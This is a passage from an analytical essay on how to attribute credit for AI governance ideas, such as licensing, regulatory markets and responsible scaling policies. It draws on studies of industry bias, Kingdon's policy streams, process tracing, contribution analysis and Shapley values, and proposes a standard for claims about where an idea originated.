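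The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies were about as rigorous as the others in most respects, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias may come from choices that these measures miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one, or not publishing a disappointing trial. Companies may also be good at picking drugs that work, in which case some of the difference isn't bias.

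The finding that careful work can still lean towards a sponsor carries over to policy papers, but the percentages don't. Nobody can count how often a paper on licensing comes out "positive", and the review measured sponsorship, which isn't the same as having an employee among the authors. Readers can see from the July paper's long list of limitations that the authors were thoughtful, but not whether they started with the right question.

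Research on company co-authors in medicine is less conclusive. *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (2018), by Kristine Rasmussen and colleagues, covers 200 company-funded trials of vaccines, drugs and devices published in leading journals. Employees of the funder co-authored 87% of the publications. Too few trials lacked a company author for the study to show what difference having one makes.

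The researchers also wrote to the lead academic authors. Of the 80 who replied, only about a third said that academics had the final say on the trial's design. Most thought the collaboration had been useful, though some described losing control over parts of it. It would be useful to ask who had the final say on the joint AI papers too. Listing an outside researcher first means little if a company could veto the text, and a company name in the middle of the list may not show how much influence the company had.

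### Evidence from AI research and public comments

Public comments are a closer comparison, because people write them to influence regulators. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American government proposals and requests for information about AI. They found little sign that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match, as one theory of capture holds. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

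This makes it less likely that companies win by overwhelming regulators with citations, but it doesn't show that companies have little influence. Tran and colleagues counted references and didn't trace whether an agency followed them. Companies also have private meetings, lobbyists and co-authored papers, none of which appear in a file of public comments. A company that has already made its case privately may not bother to include citations in its public comments.

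Tran and colleagues also mention earlier research on tobacco rules, in which opponents relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or had not been peer reviewed. In the AI comments they studied, the cited research was split almost evenly between peer-reviewed articles and preprints, and every type of commenter used both. The July paper was itself a white paper that its authors posted online. AI policy relies so heavily on work that hasn't been peer reviewed that treating it as a warning sign, as one might with tobacco, would cast doubt on nearly everybody.

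Strauss, Moure and colleagues looked at what companies choose to study in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five large AI companies and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability, and divided credit for joint papers according to each institution's share of the authors.

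They then searched titles and abstracts for areas where AI already causes trouble, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. These areas were covered by only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 93 such papers instead of 67. That is a real difference, but both groups largely neglected these areas.

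Misinformation and related abuses such as phishing accounted for about 1.5% of university papers and 0.5% of company papers. Accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, accounted for 0.8% of university papers and 1.6% of company papers. One plausible reason is that customers notice a product's errors, so a company has to fix them, whereas the victims of a phishing email are usually not the company's customers. The numbers are small and come from keyword searches, so the evidence for this is only suggestive.

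Company authors would probably bias a policy paper through what they emphasize, without needing to argue for anything false. They would write about the problems they work on, which in 2023 meant testing models before release, and give less space to harms that appear later. Strauss and colleagues found that company research had become concentrated on that kind of testing. But they also list the July paper, along with work on regulatory markets, among the exceptions in which company researchers considered what happens after release. They suggest that both commercial incentives and beliefs about existential risk encouraged the focus on testing. Many outside co-authors on the joint papers held similar beliefs, so removing the company authors might not have changed the emphasis much.

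The study tracks topics, so it can't show who first had a particular idea or who persuaded a co-author to drop one. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and the universities, so the two 2023 papers were unusual, and averages for the field may not describe them well.

A company affiliation may matter most after publication. The average company paper in the collection had 78 citations, compared with 22 for a university paper, and the advantage remained when Strauss and colleagues allowed for differences in topic. Some of that advantage must reflect better-funded research, and citations in computer science aren't the same as attention from legislators. But if company names also help a policy proposal get noticed, outsiders have a reason to invite company co-authors even when they don't need the co-authors' advice. Proposals that no company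 employee wants to sign, such as strict liability for developers, would then be at a disadvantage.

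## How credit for a shared idea can be divided

People who agree on the whole history of a governance idea can still divide the credit for it differently. Political scientists, evaluators and mathematicians have developed methods that make the division less arbitrary, but most of these methods need information that AI companies and think tanks haven't published.

### Why an idea's source doesn't explain its success

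The political scientist John Kingdon thought that searching for the source of a policy was mostly futile. Between 1976 and 1979 he did 247 interviews with people working on health and transport in and around the US government. He found that ideas came from many places and that every source had an earlier one. SuperSummary's study guide to *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, his 1984 book based on the interviews, calls this an "infinite regress".

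The idea behind California's SB 813, the law on private AI inspectors, for example, may trace back through Ball's proposal and Clark and Hadfield's paper to either Hadfield's book or the British law on regulators for lawyers, which had a history of its own. People can choose where to stop tracing according to whether they prefer to credit a university, for the book, or a government, for the British law.

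Kingdon compared communities of policy specialists to the "primeval soup" that existed before life began. Ideas float around for years while people circulate papers, hold hearings and go to lunch, and they change mostly by "the recombination of previously existing elements". *Garbage Can*, a University of Utah page of notes on Kingdon's book, quotes the passage at length. Anthropic's 2023 policy fits Kingdon's description, since people had already discussed most of its parts.

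To explain why an idea takes hold when it does, Kingdon described three largely separate streams: the problems officials are worried about, the proposals specialists are working on, and politics. The biggest changes happen when the streams meet and open a "policy window", which usually closes quickly. An advocate with a proposal ready at that moment has a large advantage. On this account, Scherer's 2016 plan for certifying AI made no progress because few politicians were worried about AI yet. By the spring of 2023, politicians were worried about GPT-4, Congress was holding hearings, and people at GovAI and OpenAI were writing a paper that discussed licences.

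The theory may also explain why licences failed anyway. According to SuperSummary, Kingdon thought a proposal survived if it was technically feasible, suited the specialists' values, and looked affordable and acceptable to politicians. Making developers publish a safety framework costs a government little, whereas licensing them would require an agency staffed by experts. This explanation is a guess, but it doesn't depend on knowing who thought of licences.

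Advocates also attach the same proposal to new problems. Levine's *in defense of institutions as "garbage cans"* retells Kingdon's example of mass transit, whose supporters first said it would cut traffic, then pollution, then dependence on foreign oil. Clark and Hadfield similarly illustrated regulatory markets with drones in 2020 and with biological weapons in 2026. Levine doesn't mind this. He cares more about whether the proposal is good, and thinks people who propose something should have to help make it work. By that standard, METR's offer to help companies draft their policies deserves more credit than having the idea first.

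Kingdon's objection is weaker when the question is only whether companies shaped rules they later had to follow. A researcher can answer that without finding the idea's original source, by identifying the limited number of people who handled it shortly before a government adopted it. Kingdon also thought the three streams mostly involved different people, but in AI one company can release the model that alarms politicians, employ some of the people who write the proposal and lobby against the bill, as OpenAI did in 2023 and 2024. Knowing who was behind an idea therefore probably explains more in AI policy than it did in 1970s transport policy.

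### Why think tank influence is hard to measure

The economist Murray Weidenbaum compared claims of credit for policy to a paternity dispute in which men volunteer that they are the father. But policy has no DNA test, according to On Think Tanks' review of his book. The review also quotes Edwin Feulner, president of the Heritage Foundation, who said of measuring influence that "we still have no clear answers". David Frum, formerly of the American Enterprise Institute, was asked which indicators were useful and replied, "None. You can't measure influence."

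Think tanks tend to sound more confident about their influence when they need money. The head of a Canadian think tank privately called measuring its impact "virtually impossible", according to Transparify's *Think Tanks by the Numbers*, while directors of several American ones often claim "enormous influence" and cite numbers as proof. Donald Abelson, a political scientist who studied North American think tanks, concluded that they had less influence than their news coverage suggested, Western University reported when he updated his book *Do Think Tanks Matter?*

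In *Think Tanks*, Leeson, Ryan and Williamson compared American states to see whether those with free-market think tanks had more of the policies the think tanks wanted, across eight economic goals. They found little evidence of this, but stronger evidence that citizens in those states held more pro-market attitudes, so any effect on policy may take a long time to appear. Nobody could run a similar study on frontier AI yet. Instead of 50 states, there are only about a dozen companies with safety policies and three main laws to compare, and the people behind them read each other's work, so the cases aren't independent.

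Public comments on proposed government rules are easier to study because officials often say which ones they considered. But Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love, who analysed 854 American federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court. A think tank named in a government document can therefore show that somebody noticed it, but would need to compare drafts to show that it influenced the text. Tran and colleagues also cite Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and a group's preferences doesn't prove capture. The same caution applies when a think tank's recommendation appears in a law.

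### Process tracing and contribution analysis

Researchers who can't compare many cases can still study one closely. In process tracing, they write down each step by which a cause would have produced a result, work out what evidence each step should have left, and look for it. They do the same for rival explanations.

If Clark and Hadfield's paper led to SB 813, somebody at Fathom, the bill's sponsor, must have learned of the paper's ideas, put them into a draft and persuaded Senator McNerney's office to use it. The claim would be wrong if Fathom's staff had settled on the design before any of them encountered those ideas. Researchers call this a hoop test, because a claim must pass it to remain possible, but passing doesn't prove the claim. An email in which a Fathom employee sent McNerney's office a page of the paper and suggested copying it would be a "smoking gun". It would nearly prove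 the claim, but its absence would prove little, since people often don't write such things down.

Some invented numbers show why the two outcomes differ so much. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a one in three chance that the paper led to the bill. If it did, there is a 40% chance that an email like this exists and researchers can find it. If it didn't, the chance is 2%. Finding the email would raise the reader's estimate from 33% to 91%, while a search that found nothing would lower it only to 23%.

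The most useful documents would be Fathom's dated first drafts, because the public versions of the bill begin after most of the private discussion. Calendars and meeting notes could show whether Hadfield or Clark ever spoke to Fathom or McNerney's staff about it. Interviews would help with what nobody recorded. An interviewer should ask an official where a clause came from before naming any organisation, because a question like "Did GovAI influence this?" makes it easy to say yes out of politeness. Officials also have their own reasons to overstate or deny outside help.

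Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, has a more modest aim. Evaluators who use it assume that a result had several causes and ask whether a particular organisation was plausibly one of them. They set out how the organisation's work was supposed to lead to the result, collect evidence for each step, consider other explanations, and then look for more evidence where the account is weakest. Finally, they make a reasoned judgement about whether the organisation contributed, without assigning it a percentage of the credit.

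This method suits METR's part in the spread of frontier safety policies. METR published a description and sample drafts, which could have shaped a company's policy only if its staff read and used them. The obvious rival explanations are Anthropic's example and the promises that companies made to governments in Seoul. An evaluator would want METR's record of which companies asked for help and when, the drafts those companies wrote before and after, and notes from their meetings. British officials who worked on the government's list of what a policy might contain could say whether they took any of it from METR. If they did, METR would deserve some credit even for the policy of a company that followed only the official list.

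### Counterfactual credit and the Shapley value

Dividing credit numerically also requires estimating what would have happened without each party. In an invented example, a think tank and an AI developer both promote a safety rule that a legislature may adopt. The chance of adoption is 0 if neither takes part, 0.2 with the think tank alone, 0.3 with the developer alone and 0.8 with both.

Counterfactual credit is the difference a party made, given what everyone else did. If *N* is the full set of parties and *v* is the chance of adoption with a given set, then:

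counterfactual credit of *i* = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

The think tank gets 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the developer gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 1.1, more than the 0.8 there was to divide. If both organisations put these figures in their annual reports, a reader who added them would count some of the effect twice.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 that always divides exactly the total. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, records how much each adds when it joins, and averages over every possible order:

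Shapley value of *i* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of parties, and the sum covers every group *S* without *i*, including the empty group. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to the group.

Two parties can join in only two orders. The think tank adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second, for an average of 0.35. The developer adds 0.3 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, for an average of 0.45. The two averages add up to 0.8, so the think tank gets about 44% of the credit and the developer 56%.

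Counterfactual credit can also add up to too little. Suppose an idea has no chance of adoption if neither party backs it, a 0.7 chance if only one does, and a 0.8 chance if both do. Each party's counterfactual credit is then only 0.1, because the other's backing alone would have given the idea a 0.7 chance. Their credits total 0.2, although together they raised the chance by 0.8. The Shapley value gives each party 0.4, the average of the 0.7 it would add alone and the 0.1 it adds when the other already backs the idea.

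A funder deciding whether to support the second organisation in that example should look at the 0.1 rather than its Shapley value, because the 0.1 is what the grant would buy. The Shapley value is more useful afterwards, when several organisations want to share credit without counting any of it twice.

It also depends on who counts as a party. Return to the original numbers and add a funder, without whom the think tank contributes nothing. The funder can't achieve anything without the think tank either. There are now six orders:

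| Order of joining | Think tank adds | Funder adds | Developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank, funder, developer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Think tank, developer, funder | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Funder, think tank, developer | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Funder, developer, think tank | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Developer, think tank, funder | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Developer, funder, think tank | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

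Counting the funder as a separate party lowers the think tank's share from 0.35 to 0.2 and the developer's from 0.45 to 0.4, and raises the outsiders' combined share from 0.35 to 0.4, even though the funder was presumably paying all along. If the think tank also couldn't work without its landlord, counting the landlord would reduce the developer's share to 0.375. Similarly, if the developer needed both its researchers and its executives, it could count them as separate parties, which in the original two-party case would lower the think tank's share from 0.35 to 0.3.

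The choice of parties matters even more for a company's own policy. A think tank can't adopt a policy for a company, so the chance of adoption with the think tank alone is zero. The think tank therefore adds nothing when it joins first, and with two parties its Shapley value can't exceed half the total. This holds even if the company copied every word of the think tank's draft and would never have thought of the idea itself. Someone who finds that unfair probably cares about who designed the policy, which the Shapley value doesn't measure.

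### Why nobody knows the real probabilities

In real cases, nobody can observe how likely adoption would have been without one of the parties. Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023 with advice from ARC Evals, and nobody can check what it would have done without that advice. The people who know most about this worked at Anthropic or advised it, and they have a stake in the answer.

Disagreements about these probabilities also produce large differences in credit. If the chance of success with both parties stays at 0.8, someone who thinks the developer was likely to succeed anyway might put its chance alone at 0.6 and the think tank's at 0.05. The think tank's Shapley value is then 0.125, or 16% of the total. Someone with more faith in think tanks might put the developer's chance alone at 0.1 and the think tank's at 0.5, which raises the think tank's value to 0.6, or 75%. Both are using the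 formula correctly, so it can't settle their disagreement.

Adoption is also a matter of degree and timing. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts adoption as successful when a government selects an idea over its competitors and formally makes it public policy. SB 813 might count as an adoption of Clark and Hadfield's idea under that definition, even though it made inspection voluntary. A think tank that gets a law passed two years sooner has done something valuable, even if it deserves no counterfactual credit for the law's existence.

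Estimates of credit are more believable for individual parts of a policy than for the whole. ARC Evals probably deserves little credit for the protections Anthropic had promised before its 2023 policy, but quite a lot for the commitment to pause. A single percentage would hide this difference.

### How three organisations describe their influence

GovAI's annual report for 2025 says that it received a growing number of requests for expert advice, including from companies writing safety policies and governments writing rules. Requests are better evidence of influence than events or publications, because someone had to think GovAI's advice was worth asking for. But the report doesn't give the number of requests or identify a passage that a company changed as a result.

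Some of this work happened in private. In February 2025, GovAI held a reception in Paris on what role outside parties should have in safety frameworks. The reception was under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule helps people speak freely, but it also means that if a company adopted an idea it heard there, nobody who attended could properly say whose idea it was.

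GovAI's best claim to influence is probably Markus Anderljung's formal role as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice, a document that governments use. Outsiders could compare the code's several drafts, but they would need notes or interviews to learn which changes he proposed. GovAI researchers also proposed STREAM, a standard for how companies report tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and its influence could be easier to trace. If a company said in a report on a new model that it had followed STREAM, that would be direct evidence of use.

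The most precise figures are about training. About 60% of former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. The fellowship may not be the reason. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and took 81 fellows, so it could choose people who were likely to do well anyway. A fair test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The director's introduction gives the number of fellows as 74 rather than 81, a difference that needs explaining.

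METR claims to have prototyped the approach behind many developers' safety policies. This is well supported in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic publicly credited ARC Evals, and an adopter's testimony is much stronger evidence than the adviser's own account. METR hasn't published anything similar from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the claim about "many developers" rests mainly on the resemblance between the policies.

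Anthropic claims that its policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards. The best evidence for this would be a competitor saying publicly that it had started with Anthropic's text, but competitors have little reason to say so.

None of these organisations seems to be making things up, and they may be understating their influence in places. A post on On Think Tanks argues that claims of influence are political acts because they are claims of power over others. A minister may dislike reading that a think tank wrote part of a law, so a think tank that wants to be invited back has a reason not to mention it. The lack of a claim is therefore weak evidence that an organisation had no effect.

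### A minimum standard for an origin claim

An organisation that says an idea began with it, or outside the companies, should give six pieces of information. The information wouldn't prove the claim, but it would let others check it. The table gives all six for Anthropic's 2023 policy.

| What to state | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|
| The idea | A developer should match its safeguards to what its models can do |
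| The version | A published policy in which the developer promises to pause if its protections fall short |
| The date | Anthropic published on 19 September 2023 and ARC Evals published its general description a week later, but the earlier drafts are private |
| Employers | Paul Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center and had worked at OpenAI, while Dario Amodei ran Anthropic |
| Funders | Open Philanthropy had given the Alignment Research Center about $1.5 million, and its co-founder was married to Anthropic's president |
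| Evidence of use | Anthropic credited the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing |

These entries support the claim that Anthropic based its policy on an outside group's framework, but anyone saying that the idea came from "outside the companies" would need to explain that Christiano had worked at one.

The version is the easiest item to abuse. An organisation shouldn't claim credit for a detailed law just because it once published a general sentence on the same subject. It should describe the version that the adopter used and say what the adopter left out. The entry for employers should include contracts and second jobs, such as Yonadav Shavit's contract with OpenAI. The entry for funders should include donors with a known stake in a developer. GovAI, for example, would mention that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of its supporters in 2025, gets most of its money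 from an early Anthropic investor.

Evidence that an idea was used should mean a changed draft, a statement by the adopter or copied text. Downloads, press coverage and meetings with officials show only that people had a chance to use it. Many good proposals will never have stronger evidence than that, but their authors can still truthfully say they proposed the ideas.
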